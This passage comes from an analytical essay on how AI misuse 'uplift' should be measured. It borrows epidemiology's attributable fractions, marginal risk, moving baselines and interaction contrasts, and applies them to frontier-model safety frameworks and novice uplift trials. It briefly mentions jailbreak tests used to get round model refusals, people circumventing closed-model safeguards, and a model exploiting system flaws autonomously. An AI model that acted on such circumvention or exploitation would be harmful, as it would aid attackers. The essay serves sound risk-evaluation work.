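| 5 weeks | 63% | 39% | 38% |
| 10 weeks | 86% | 63% | 27% |
| 20 weeks | 98% | 86% | 12% |
| 30 weeks | 99.8% | 95% | 5% |

The model helps equally in every row and speeds up every project, so the etiologic fraction is always 100%. Comparing the rates at which people finish, instead of the proportions who have finished, would give a third answer of 50% in every row. Greenland and Robins treat this rate-based figure as a separate quantity that can differ from both of the others.

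A short study can miss an effect too. Someone who needs four weeks to finish with a model and eight without it would add to the measured difference in a six-week study, but not in a two-week or 12-week one. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) found no significant difference in completion of the whole workflow after eight weeks, although people with models finished one of its tasks about six days sooner on average.

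The observed difference is also a net figure, since a model may mislead some people while helping others. In Suzuki's hypothetical study, the usual formula attributes 8.5% of cases in the population to the exposure, but 42.4% of the cases would not have occurred without it. Suzuki notes that a positive result from the usual formula is only a lower bound on the etiologic fraction.

The table's least realistic assumption is that nobody gives up. People lose interest, run out of money or get caught. Someone who would have abandoned a project in week 12, but finishes it in week 6 with a model's help, is a type 2 case no matter how long the follow-up is. A model that only makes a task faster can therefore produce harm that would never have occurred without it.

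### Faster attacks on old weaknesses

AI-assisted cyberattacks are a current example. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has seen a marked increase in them since September 2026, as Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. The agency said that none of the exploited weaknesses were new and that the tools gave attackers no new capability. It nevertheless described "an uplift in capability", because the attackers' software works faster than people, searches exhaustively and costs little to run at scale.

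These statements are consistent if uplift includes speed and cost. Even so, some of the attacks might not have happened without AI. The NCSC said that AI can find in minutes a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years. During those years, the owner might have changed the key or closed the system, which would have prevented the break-in. An earlier NCSC assessment described system owners as already in a race, and expected AI to increase attacks on systems that lacked the latest security fixes. When defenders are racing to fix a weakness, an earlier attack may succeed where a later one would have failed. Low cost also adds to the harm, because an attacker who can afford more attempts can reach more victims.

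### Which harms to count

There is a good case for counting only excess harm when the aim is prevention. Greenland and Robins recommend the excess fraction when it matters only whether something happens by a given time. One of their examples is the drug oxytocin's effect on deaths during delivery. For public health, it matters whether a death occurs before delivery ends, not exactly when. Similarly, someone deciding whether to restrict a model for two years wants to know how many attacks the restriction would prevent in that time. Estimating the excess fraction also requires no assumptions about mechanism, unlike estimating the etiologic fraction. And the etiologic fraction is not very informative for a tool that people use for everything. If AI shortens nearly every project by an afternoon, its etiologic fraction is near 100% for nearly every harm that results from a project.

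The machine-gunner is still responsible for the soldier's death even if the shell was on its way. *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* notes that courts count an exposure as a cause if the outcome would otherwise have happened later. Victims also lose something when a harm comes early. *Causal models in epidemiology* gives the example of a workplace allergen that may bring on asthma earlier in workers who would eventually have developed it anyway, and suggests counting such cases in the exposure's total burden. Greenland and Robins similarly argue that dormitories would prevent homeless people from freezing to death even if some soon died of something else, and that a society may well want to count the deaths from cold.

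Prevention can also go wrong if researchers ignore redundant causes. In Gatto and Campbell's liver cancer example, researchers might overlook a toxin that usually acts first, because many of its victims would later have developed cancer through alcohol and hepatitis. A campaign against alcohol would then barely reduce the number of cases. Similarly, if either of two rival models could supply the help needed to cause a harm, removing one might prevent nothing, and an evaluator who considered each alone could clear both.

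Where timing matters, Greenland and Robins prefer to measure it directly, for example as years of life lost. This requires a good comparison group, but not knowing which cases the exposure caused. In the liver cancer example, Poole calculates that the 100 people with the gene variant lost a total of 20 years of cancer-free life because of it, or 2.4 months each. The average doesn't show how many people the variant affected, and Poole points out that the same 20 years could be five people losing four years each or three people losing 6.7. (Poole says the first is correct, but by Gatto and Campbell's own classification the variant affected three people.) Similarly, if a model saves people an average of one week, it could mean that everyone finishes a week sooner, or that one person in ten finishes ten weeks sooner. The second would worry an evaluator more if defenders needed those ten weeks.

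An excess fraction can convey some information about timing if it is calculated for a well-chosen date. Greenland and Robins compare Tay-Sachs disease, which kills in early childhood, with Huntington's disease, which usually kills well into adulthood. Both have etiologic fractions for death near 100%. By age 20, the excess fraction is near 100% for Tay-Sachs and near zero for Huntington's. Saying that harm involving a model "would have happened anyway" also requires a date, because the harm might have happened anyway by the end of the decade but not by next month.

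Neither fraction counts a harm that a model makes worse without making it earlier or more likely. Greenland and Robins suggest treating each degree of severity as a separate outcome with its own date. If an attack would have caused $1 million of damage without a model and caused $100 million with it, losses would have reached $1 million anyway but reached $100 million only because of the model.

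## What should the model be compared with?

To say what would have happened without a model, an evaluator has to say what people would have used instead. Researchers who run an uplift study settle this when they decide which tools to give the comparison group. Suppose that 40 of every 100 people complete a task with a new model. With invented figures for the comparison group, the results might be:

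| The comparison group has | Successes per 100 without the new model | Risk difference | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only tools from before generative AI | 10 | 30 points | 4.0 |
| A present-day search engine | 16 | 24 points | 2.5 |
| The developer's previous model | 35 | 5 points | 1.1 |
| Everything now available, including rival and open-weight models | 40 | 0 points | 1.0 |

Generative AI produces text, images or code. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run, because its developer has published the learned numbers that make it work. All four rows describe the same new model, yet one evaluator could truthfully report that it quadruples success and another that it makes no difference.

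### What each comparison is for

The first row shows how much AI as a whole has changed what people can do. A government could use it to decide how much to spend on defences, and it suits a threshold that should still mean the same thing in five years. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's main policy on severe risks, uses such a baseline for biological and chemical risks. A model reaches "High" capability if it gives novices meaningful help relative to the tools available in 2021. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI wrote to meet its legal obligations, keeps the same baseline.

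OpenAI also compares against the world before frontier AI when deciding which risks to track. One of its five criteria is that a risk be "net new", meaning that people could not already bring about the outcome with existing tools, such as those of 2021. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that the framework covers only risks that meet all five criteria. The objection is weaker than it looks for this criterion, because OpenAI counts an outcome as new if people could not previously achieve it at the same scale or cost. A familiar kind of attack could therefore qualify if it became much cheaper.

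Comparing a model with internet search shows whether it does more than retrieve what is already public. This helps a developer decide whether the model needs safeguards that a search engine doesn't. The comparison is also practical, since researchers can easily give a control group a search engine. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in a study for Amazon, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. Specialists sometimes rated the instructions in model-assisted plans as equal to an expert's, but such ratings alone don't show uplift, because people might have done about as well without the model. The study confirmed a material uplift in only one of four domains.

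Gupta and colleagues define uplift as what a model adds to other publicly available research and tools. By 2026 those tools include free chatbots and open-weight models, so a control group with only a traditional search engine has less than the public has. Their study also compared plans that participants wrote without the model on the first day with the same plans after participants revised them with the model on the second. No group revised its plans with a search engine alone, so the measured improvement includes whatever people would have gained from another day's work.

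A developer can compare a new model with the previous one to find out whether its earlier safety assessment still holds. OpenAI ordinarily requires no additional safety measures for a model adapted from one below the High threshold, unless it has reason to expect a significant increase in capability. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares many of the new model's safety results with those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Readers can see whether Astra behaves better than Sol, but not how much either would help someone who otherwise had no AI. The choice of test can also favour the newer model. In one test of jailbreaks (prompts meant to get round a model's refusals), OpenAI expected the earlier models to do worse because the prompts had been written to defeat them.

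The last row is the relevant comparison for an individual release. A company that wants to know what will change when it releases or withdraws a model should assume that everyone else's tools remain available. This is also the hardest comparison to make experimentally, because the control group would need access to every rival model and enough time to find out which one works best.

### Marginal risk

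The term for the risk that a model adds beyond existing tools is marginal risk. In AI policy, the idea comes from the debate over whether developers should publish the weights of their models. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) traces it to a policy brief by Rishi Bommasani, Sayash Kapoor and others, who asked people to judge open models "relative to (a) closed models or (b) pre-existing technologies". Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, then turned the idea into a procedure with six steps, borrowing from the way computer security specialists analyse threats:

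1. Identify the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have.
2. Establish how much risk already exists without open models.
3. Establish what defences already exist.
4. Give evidence of the risk that open models add.
5. Assess how easily society could defend against the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found the analysis incomplete in six. They concluded that none of the six was enough by itself to show that open models had increased the risk, though they didn't conclude that the six were wrong. People had disagreed partly because they each analysed different steps.

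Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for software that finds security flaws automatically, because attackers already had such software and defenders could use AI too. They judged it considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent. Image-editing software had long made such pictures possible, but open models made it much easier for people without special skills to produce them.

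These verdicts can go out of date. The verdict on security flaws assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that Astra, with the right tools and access, could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. Astra is not an open-weight model, but someone assessing open models today could not reuse the 2024 analysis unchanged.

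*Sociotechnical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Information Access* (2024) applies the framework to search, where the natural comparison for AI-assisted search is the web search people already have. The paper also notes that the framework sets out steps but no exact criteria for assessment. Two analysts could complete all six steps, agree on the marginal risk and still disagree about whether it was acceptable.

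Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework doesn't weigh the added risk against the benefits of releasing a model or the downsides of withholding it, and that it can't cover dangers nobody has thought of. The framework also leaves the choice of baseline open, allowing comparison with the status quo, a closed release or a hypothetical alternative. They warn against assuming that a closed model is safe, since people can get round its safeguards. A claim that the marginal risk is low is therefore incomplete without the baseline used.

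### When a rival releases first

OpenAI has written marginal risk into its own rules. A section of the Preparedness Framework deals with the possibility that another developer releases a model of High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. (Critical is the level above High, for capabilities that create a qualitatively new kind of threat.) Such a release could raise the risk in the world so much that OpenAI's safeguards would prevent little of it. If OpenAI can rigorously confirm that this has happened, it may adjust the safeguards that it requires of itself, but only if it:

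- judges that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- publicly acknowledges the adjustment;
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support this.

This text dates from 15 April 2025. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* announced the company would revise the framework, but gave no new wording for this provision. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still linked to the 2025 update when it declared Astra the company's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity.

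The provision drew criticism when it appeared, as Fortune (2025) reported. One worry is a race to the bottom. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) argues that when one company adopts weaker or less verifiable conditions for triggering safeguards, others face pressure to match it. OpenAI included the third condition to avoid such a race, and it does prevent OpenAI from becoming the least careful company. But it sets no fixed minimum, so if the least careful rival weakened its safeguards again, OpenAI could do the same and remain the more protective of the two.

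The first condition should prevent this, because it refers to the overall risk. But when dangerous help is freely available elsewhere, hardly any change by a single company will meaningfully increase that risk, so the condition is least effective in the situation OpenAI wrote it for. The requirement to acknowledge an adjustment publicly may be more useful, since outsiders could at least see what had happened and object.

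Outside this provision, OpenAI also takes other companies into account. Its internal safety group considers the "baseline risk from other deployments" whenever it judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, and the framework does not apply the three conditions to that judgement. The policy therefore has two baselines. A model can count as dangerous because it greatly exceeds the tools of 2021, but then need less protection because competitors' models also exceed those tools.

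### Five models that each add nothing

Suppose five developers each release an equivalent model. The chance of some harm is 1% a year if none of the models is available and 5% if at least one is, because anyone who would misuse one could just as easily misuse another. Each model adds four percentage points compared with a world that has none of them, but nothing compared with a world that has the other four. Five evaluators could therefore each correctly report a marginal risk of zero, although the models together have added four points.

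This is the same redundancy that makes each of two simultaneous causes look harmless, but with five companies. If the models come out one at a time, the first evaluator reports four points and the other four report zero, so every developer has a reason to wait for another to release first. The averaging method for dividing up a harm would give each model 0.8 points. Those shares add up to four, but no developer could reduce the risk by 0.8 points by withdrawing its model.

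Real models are seldom perfect substitutes. Suppose instead that each model's safeguards independently stop 90% of the people who try to misuse it, and that these people try all five models. Then 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, get help from at least one. Withdrawing any one model lowers this to 34%. The five separate reductions add up to 33 points, less than the 41 points from withdrawing all five, so assessing each model individually still misses some of their joint effect. If one of the five has no safeguards, everyone gets help, and withdrawing any one of the other four doesn't reduce the number of people who do.

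The philosopher Derek Parfit analysed cases like this in "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics", a chapter of *Reasons and Persons* (1984). One mistake is to think that if an act is wrong because of its effects, only the effects of that particular act matter. Parfit imagines two people who shoot a third at the same moment, when either shot alone would have killed the victim. Neither shooter made a difference, since the victim would have died anyway, but it would be absurd to conclude that neither did anything wrong. Parfit argues that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone.

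The set needs a limit, or any bystander could be added to it. Parfit counts only the smallest group of people who would have prevented the harm if they had all acted differently. In the example of the equivalent models, that group is all five developers. A sixth company whose model is useless for the task is not in the group.

Parfit still accepted some marginal reasoning. Another of the five mistakes is to credit each member of a group with an equal share of what the group achieves. Suppose four people can save a hundred trapped miners by standing on a platform that raises a lift. If a fifth person is ready to stand on it too, one of the four should leave to save ten other people elsewhere, even though an equal share of the hundred would be 25. A developer might argue similarly that the dangerous capability will be available whatever it does, so it should release its model and add some benefits.

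The developer is partly right about its own choice. If it alone holds back, people lose whatever good its model would have done, and the risk stays at 5%. If one of the five models has open weights, the developers can no longer remove the risk even by acting together, because nobody can recall the copies, as Kapoor and colleagues point out. Parfit's principle for joint benefits also includes the condition that each member of the group believes enough of the others will act, which a company that expects its rivals to release regardless does not meet.

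But this only shows that the decision is too big for one company. A government that can set rules for all five can choose between 1% and 5%, but it would not see that choice if all five reported zero marginal risk. The developers partly accept this. Anterola and colleagues quote Anthropic describing safety as "a collective action problem" and Google DeepMind writing that its measures protect society only if all relevant organisations provide similar protection.

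Anterola and colleagues propose common minimum thresholds and a shared way to measure whether a model has reached them. For misuse, they compare the harm expected with AI to the harm expected without it. By that comparison, all five equivalent models would cross the same threshold, whichever came out first. This works well for deciding who must have safeguards, but not for measuring total risk, because adding the five results would give 20 points instead of four. Measuring the total requires treating the models as a group and comparing having any of them with having none.

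Common thresholds will take time to establish. Anterola and colleagues describe the values in their cyber calculation as illustrative and found the evidence on biological risk too limited to support a number. Enforcing them would also require an oversight body with the power to audit companies and impose consequences.

### A baseline that keeps rising

Comparing a new model with everything now available can also hide the total uplift from successive models, because each one becomes part of the baseline for the next. Suppose that 10% of people could complete a task before generative AI, and that each new model raises that share by five percentage points over what was already possible. After eight releases, 50% can do it, five times the original share, but each evaluation would have reported an uplift of only five points.

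Open-weight models stay in the baseline for good, so any rise they cause is hard to reverse. The baseline may also rise quickly. In an April 2026 plan for cybersecurity, OpenAI predicted that the most advanced cyber capability was unlikely to stay with a few leading American laboratories for long. A model that adds a great deal to the baseline at release might therefore add very little a year later, even though it is just as capable.

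Even if each comparison between neighbouring models is sound, readers can't always add up the differences to find the total change across the series. In the Astra system card, OpenAI cautions that scores from earlier cards are generally not directly comparable with the new ones, because its tests, graders and policies have changed.

Control groups can drift in the same way. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists unsanctioned use of AI by the control group as a threat to a trial's validity. In the first row of the table at the start, 40% succeed with the model and 10% without it. If a third of the control group secretly used an equally good model, 20% of that group would succeed, and the measured uplift would fall from 30 points to 20. The same paper notes that many capability thresholds don't specify whether the person used for comparison has AI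 help. As AI becomes an ordinary tool, the same wording could come to mean a different threshold.

A baseline with a fixed date avoids the drift but becomes harder to reproduce every year. Researchers can't give a participant in 2026 the internet of 2021, or remove what that person has since learned from chatbots. That knowledge would make the uplift look too small. People who have come to rely on AI might also do worse without it than they would have in 2021, which would make the uplift look too large.

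Estimates of total harm have a similar weakness. Anterola and colleagues base their cyber baseline without AI on an early 2026 estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year (range $100 billion to $1 trillion). That estimate covers actual damage, and some criminals were probably already using AI when they caused it. The calculation would count any such damage in the baseline and so would not attribute it to AI.

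The choice between a fixed and a moving baseline matters a lot for AI that speeds up AI research. One of OpenAI's tests for Critical capability in this area is whether a model brings about a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeps doing so for several months. Anterola and colleagues would instead estimate the trend in the rate of AI progress and check whether a model breaks it. If analysts kept updating that trend with recent data, progress could become five times faster through a series of small accelerations without any single model standing out, even though the change would be obvious when measured against 2024.

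## How is joint action between two causes measured?

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), an issue brief from an AI industry body, raises the concern that specialised biological software could reshape biosecurity, "particularly when coupled with agents" built on the most advanced models. To check this, an evaluator would have to compare four groups of people: those with neither the agent nor the software, those with only the agent, those with only the software, and those with both. Testing the agent and the software separately wouldn't be enough, because each might do little without the other.

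Epidemiologists have long made comparisons of this kind, and their standard example is asbestos and smoking. Pearce and Greenland (2023), in *On causal and preventive interdependence*, use these illustrative figures for cases of lung cancer per 1,000 people over ten years, and assume that the differences are entirely causal:

| | No asbestos | Asbestos |
|---|---|---|
| Don't smoke | 1 | 5 |
| Smoke | 10 | 35 |

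### Four measures, two answers

Asbestos alone adds 4 cases to the background of 1, and smoking alone adds 9. If the two effects simply added up, people with both exposures would have 14 cases. They have 35. The interaction contrast measures the excess:

interaction contrast = R11 − R10 − R01 + R00 = 35 − 10 − 5 + 1 = 21 per 1,000

R11 is the risk with both exposures, R10 the risk with smoking only, R01 the risk with asbestos only, and R00 the risk with neither. A contrast of zero means the effects add. Any other value is called additive interaction.

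Some studies yield only risk ratios, so epidemiologists also divide the contrast by R00. The result is the relative excess risk due to interaction, or RERI:

RERI = RR11 − RR10 − RR01 + 1 = 35 − 10 − 5 + 1 = 21

The two answers match only because the background risk is 1 per 1,000. *A Tutorial on Interaction* (VanderWeele and Knol, 2014) gives invented risks in which the contrast is 2 per hundred for both men and women, but the RERI is 1 for men and 2 for women because women's background risk is half as high. The sign of the RERI is therefore more useful than its size. Like the risk ratio, the RERI cannot be calculated in an uplift study where nobody succeeds without help.

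Rothman's synergy index divides the joint effect by the sum of the separate effects:

synergy index = (RR11 − 1) / [(RR10 − 1) + (RR01 − 1)] = 34/13 ≈ 2.6

These three measures all compare the joint effect with a sum. The fourth compares it with a product:

multiplicative ratio = RR11 / (RR10 × RR01) = 35/50 = 0.7

Asbestos multiplies a non-smoker's risk by 5. If it did the same to smokers, their risk would rise from 10 to 50, but it rises only to 35. The joint effect is larger than the sum of the separate effects but smaller than their product, so we can't say whether asbestos and smoking interact without specifying an additive or multiplicative scale. VanderWeele and Knol find the same pattern in real data from 1986, with about 30 more cases per 1,000 than adding the effects would give and a multiplicative ratio of 0.78.

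The scales also disagree for causes other than asbestos. If two factors both have an effect and their effects multiply exactly, the RERI equals (RR10 − 1) × (RR01 − 1), which can't be zero. Any two factors that both have an effect must therefore interact on at least one of the scales, so saying only that they "interact" adds almost no information.

Two kinds of interaction are present on every scale. In a pure interaction, a factor has an effect in one group and none in another. For example, certain gene variants seem to affect lung cancer risk only in people who smoke. In a crossover interaction, the factor helps one group and harms another. In one breast cancer trial, tamoxifen gave better results for most patients but worse ones for those under 50 with low progesterone receptor levels.

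### Counting cases

In 1980 Rothman, Greenland and Alexander Walker argued that public health decisions call for the additive scale, because the harm or benefit of a decision depends on how many cases it causes or prevents. Suppose a programme can protect 1,000 people who would otherwise be exposed to asbestos. If they are smokers, it prevents 25 of their 35 cases, or 71%. (Pearce and Greenland mistakenly print 61%.) If they are non-smokers, it prevents 4. The risk ratio for asbestos is 5 among non-smokers and 3.5 among smokers, so a planner who went by ratios would protect non-smokers first and prevent fewer cases.

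VanderWeele and Knol describe a more dangerous version of the mistake. Oral contraceptives multiply the risk of blood clots by about the same amount whether or not a woman carries a mutation called factor V Leiden. But carriers start with roughly seven times the risk, so the same ratio means roughly seven times as many extra clots per woman. Someone who looked only at the ratio might wrongly conclude that carriers needn't worry about the mutation when choosing a contraceptive.

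An evaluator deciding whose access to a model to restrict should likewise compare the extra successes in each group, not the ratios.

Most epidemiologists now accept the argument in principle. *Choosing Statistical Models to Assess Biological Interaction as a Departure from Additivity* (Thompson and Zhao, 2020) quotes a 2007 reporting guideline that described a consensus in favour of the additive scale for public health and clinical decisions. However, VanderWeele and Knol cite a 2009 review of 75 studies in leading epidemiology journals, which found that 61% had looked at interaction in some way but only one had reported an additive measure. They suspect that researchers use the multiplicative measure for convenience, because standard software for logistic regression, the usual statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes, produces it automatically.

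A serious argument for ratios is that they may vary less from one population to another. In a review of 125 meta-analyses, results differed detectably between studies in 47% of the meta-analyses when measured as risk differences, and in 35% when measured as odds ratios. VanderWeele and Knol caution that the ratio tests may have been worse at detecting variation. If ratios are more stable, an evaluator could use them to apply a trial's result to a different population, but would still have to convert the answer into a number of cases before deciding anything.

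### Two stages that never meet

Rothman, Greenland and Walker also wrote about "biologic interaction", which they defined as "the interdependent operation of two or more causes to produce disease". Several writers used the excess over additivity to measure this interaction, but critics objected that one can infer very little about biology from a statistical excess.

Jack Siemiatycki and Duncan Thomas made this objection in 1981 using the example of a disease that develops in two independent stages. Each stage normally has a 1% chance of occurring. One exposure raises the chance of stage 1 to 2%, and another raises the chance of stage 2 to 5%. Neither exposure changes the other's effect on its stage. VanderWeele and Knol calculate the resulting risks as 1 case per 10,000 people with neither exposure, 2 with the first, 5 with the second and 10 with both. The multiplicative ratio is exactly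 1, but the interaction contrast is 10 − 2 − 5 + 1 = 4, so the additive scale indicates synergy even though the exposures act on different stages.

I think the objection defeats the word "biologic" and leaves the public health argument standing.

Of the ten cases among people with both exposures, four occur in people who got through stage 1 only because of the first exposure and through stage 2 only because of the second (1% × 4%). Removing either exposure would have prevented all four, so these cases need both causes in Rothman's sense, even though each acts at a different stage. Olli Miettinen defined synergism this way in 1982, as the existence of instances in which both factors are needed, with no reference to biology.

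A harmful project with several steps resembles this disease. If a model helps with step 1 and another tool helps with a later step, their joint effect on the whole project can exceed the sum of their separate effects even if neither makes the other work better. A positive contrast would therefore be a reason to worry about people who have both, but not evidence that the model had become good at operating the tool.

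### Cases that need both causes

VanderWeele and Robins devised a test for whether such cases exist. If nothing confounds the effects of the two factors, some people must get the outcome with both factors but not with only one of them whenever

R11 − R10 − R01 > 0

For asbestos and smoking this is 35 − 10 − 5 = 20. Among 1,000 people with both exposures, 35 get cancer. At most 10 of them would have got it with smoking alone, and at most 5 with asbestos alone. Even if those groups don't overlap, that leaves 20 people who would not have got cancer from either exposure alone.

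Oddly, such a person might still have become ill with neither exposure, if each exposure on its own would have been protective. This can't happen if neither factor ever prevents the outcome in anyone. Under that assumption a weaker condition is enough:

R11 − R10 − R01 + R00 > 0

This is a positive interaction contrast. Anyone who would become ill with neither exposure would also become ill with either one alone, so the first formula subtracts that person twice, and the last term adds them back once. An evaluator who wants to exclude the odd cases without making the assumption can subtract R00 instead of adding it. The asbestos figures also pass that test, with a result of 19.

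The three thresholds for the RERI are 0 if neither factor is ever preventive, 1 without that assumption, and 2 for the strictest version. VanderWeele and Knol give an example from a study of diarrhoea. Rotavirus alone multiplied the risk by 2.63, the parasite *Giardia* alone by 1.13, and the two together by 10.72. The RERI was about 8, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.1 to 18.9. The whole interval lies above 2, which is strong evidence that some people became ill only because they had both infections.

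The assumption that a factor never prevents the outcome is hard to defend for AI models, because a model can mislead someone who would have succeeded alone. The first condition is safer, but it is useless when success is common. If 55% of people succeed with one aid and 50% with another, the two figures add up to more than 100%, so no success rate among people with both aids could meet the condition.

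Failing the test proves nothing in any case. Pearce and Greenland show why with a group of just two people:

| | Neither factor | First only | Second only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1, for whom either factor is enough | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Person 2, who needs both | No | No | No | Yes |
| Average risk | 0% | 50% | 50% | 100% |

The contrast is 100 − 50 − 50 + 0 = 0, so the effects add exactly, even though person 2 gets the outcome only when both factors are present. The averages would be the same if one person responded only to the first factor and the other only to the second, which would involve no joint action.

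If neither factor ever prevents the outcome, the interaction contrast equals the number of people who need both factors for the outcome to occur minus the number for whom either alone is enough. With an AI model and a human adviser, there could easily be users of both kinds, since some would treat the two as substitutes and others would need both. The two groups could then cancel out, and the average effects would look additive.

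By the same arithmetic, the 21 in the asbestos table is a minimum. The four risks are consistent with up to 4 people for whom either exposure would have been enough, and each such person raises the number who need both by one. That number could therefore be anything from 21 to 25.

*Sharp bounds on sufficient-cause interactions under the assumption of no redundancy* (Lee, 2017) gives the general reason for this problem. A sufficient cause may require a factor's presence, require its absence, or not involve it, so two factors allow nine classes of sufficient cause. Researchers observe only four risks, which aren't enough to determine nine unknowns. They can test for joint causes and set limits on how common they are, but they can't estimate how common without further assumptions. If neither factor is ever preventive, only four classes remain. Even then, as the range from 21 to 25 shows, the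 answer depends on how many people complete more than one sufficient cause.

### Why interaction needs a bigger study

The interaction contrast combines the errors of four estimates. Suppose researchers divide N participants equally among the four groups, and the outcome has the same variance, σ², in each. To estimate a model's average effect, they compare the half who have the model with the half who don't, and the variance of the estimate is 4σ²/N. To estimate the contrast, they combine the means of all four quarters, and the variance is 16σ²/N. The standard error is twice as large, so they need four times as many participants to detect an interaction the same size as the model's average effect, and sixteen times as many if the interaction is half that size.

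Even a large study may not show how two causes act together. Lee analysed blood pressure data from 4,897 people. Hypertension affected 27% of those who were both overweight and at least 40 years old, 15% of those who were only older, 11% of those who were only overweight, and 4% of those who were neither. Lee calculated that at least 4% of people would complete a sufficient cause that required both excess weight and older age, but the lower confidence limit for that figure reached zero. The data established that weight and age acted jointly in some way, but not that any sufficient cause required both.

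Uplift studies are far smaller. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues had 153 participants in two groups. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports that only about 6% of them succeeded at all three core tasks, and that precisely estimating the effect of the models alone would take a larger sample. If the researchers had split the same people into four groups, each with that success rate, the margin of error on the interaction contrast would have been roughly ±15 percentage points. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes an uplift study in which five participants tried to reproduce the results of scientific papers. The study found a significant benefit from AI agents but was too small to examine seriously whether the benefit differed between fields.

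*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends that researchers choose their subgroups in advance and calculate the sample size they need to detect interactions. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard, makes the more modest recommendation that researchers state clearly what an uplift study does and doesn't have the statistical power to show.

There is also a case for studies with little statistical power. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study too small for significant results, argues that directly observing people working with AI has important uses beyond testing hypotheses. This seems right for joint action, because watching how a participant combines a model's advice with another tool could reveal how the two work together. No contrast can do that, though observation wouldn't show how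 often the combination matters.

### What a factorial uplift study would report

A factorial study varies two factors independently, so that every combination occurs. Researchers might give a model to a random half of the participants, then give a training course to a random half of those with the model and a random half of those without it. The most useful data to publish would be the number of participants and successes in each of the four groups.

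Many papers instead report only a product term, the part of a regression model that represents interaction. In logistic regression, this term corresponds to a multiplicative ratio of odds, which is close to the ratio of risks when the outcome is rare. But the same ratio can occur whether the joint effect is larger or smaller than the sum of the separate effects. The asbestos table has a ratio of 0.7 and a contrast of +21. Risks of 10, 20, 20 and 28 per 1,000 also have a ratio of 0.7, but their contrast is −2. Pearce and Greenland consider it essential to present the separate and joint effects themselves.

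Separate risk ratios for each subgroup don't show which group is in more danger. In the 1986 data, asbestos multiplied the risk by 6.1 among non-smokers and by 4.7 among smokers. But compared with people who had neither exposure, the risk was 6.1 times as high for asbestos alone, 8.6 times for smoking alone and 40.9 times for both, so smokers exposed to asbestos were in the most danger. VanderWeele and Knol recommend using one reference group throughout, giving the actual risks where possible, and reporting both additive and multiplicative measures with confidence intervals.

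It also matters whether the researchers assigned both factors at random. VanderWeele and Knol imagine a randomised housing programme for homeless adults that works better for those with part-time jobs. The city would learn who should be offered housing first, but not whether finding jobs for the others would make the programme work better for them, because having a job may just be a sign of better mental health. Similarly, if a model helped trained people more than untrained people, that alone wouldn't show that training the others would make the model more useful to them.

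*Tool and Trainer?* (2025) describes a factorial experiment on a harmless task, cancer diagnosis. Some participants had AI help while they were learning, some while they were making diagnoses, some at both times and some at neither. The mean accuracies were:

| | No AI during the task | AI during the task |
|---|---|---|
| No AI during training | 67.8% | 75.5% |
| AI during training | 71.0% | 81.3% |

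From these figures, the interaction contrast is 2.6 percentage points and the multiplicative ratio is 1.03, so the joint effect is slightly larger than both the sum and the product of the separate effects. The four averages alone don't show whether chance could explain the excess, or that any diagnosis needed both kinds of help. AI help during the task reduced false alarms but increased missed cancers, so it must have turned some correct answers into wrong ones. The weaker condition therefore doesn't apply. The stronger condition fails because 81.3 − 75.5 − 71.0 is far below zero.

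No published trial of uplift towards serious harm appears to have randomised two factors and reported all four cells. Gupta and colleagues compare the designs of eleven studies, including their own, and label none of them factorial. One of the eleven, a 2024 trial by OpenAI, recruited 50 experts and 50 students and so could compare four groups, but researchers can't assign expertise at random. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compares novices who had models with novices who had only the internet, and also uses results from experts who had only the internet. It lacks the fourth cell, experts who had models, so nobody can calculate from its results whether expertise and a model reinforce or substitute for each other.

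## What have trials with novices found?

Most uplift studies vary one factor, access to a model. Many recruit novices, because a common worry is that models will give unskilled people abilities that used to take years of training. The research nonprofit Active Site ran the largest such trial in a physical laboratory (Hong and colleagues) in Massachusetts in the summer of 2025. For eight weeks, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked on five biological tasks, three of which made up a core sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to have the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to have the internet with AI tools blocked.

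The researchers registered the main outcome in advance, and the staff who judged the results didn't know which group each result came from. All participants had four hours of training in using language models before the researchers divided them into groups. They then received goals but no technical instruction, and could make as many attempts as they liked. The models ran without the filters that normally screen for dangerous requests, so those filters can't explain a small effect.

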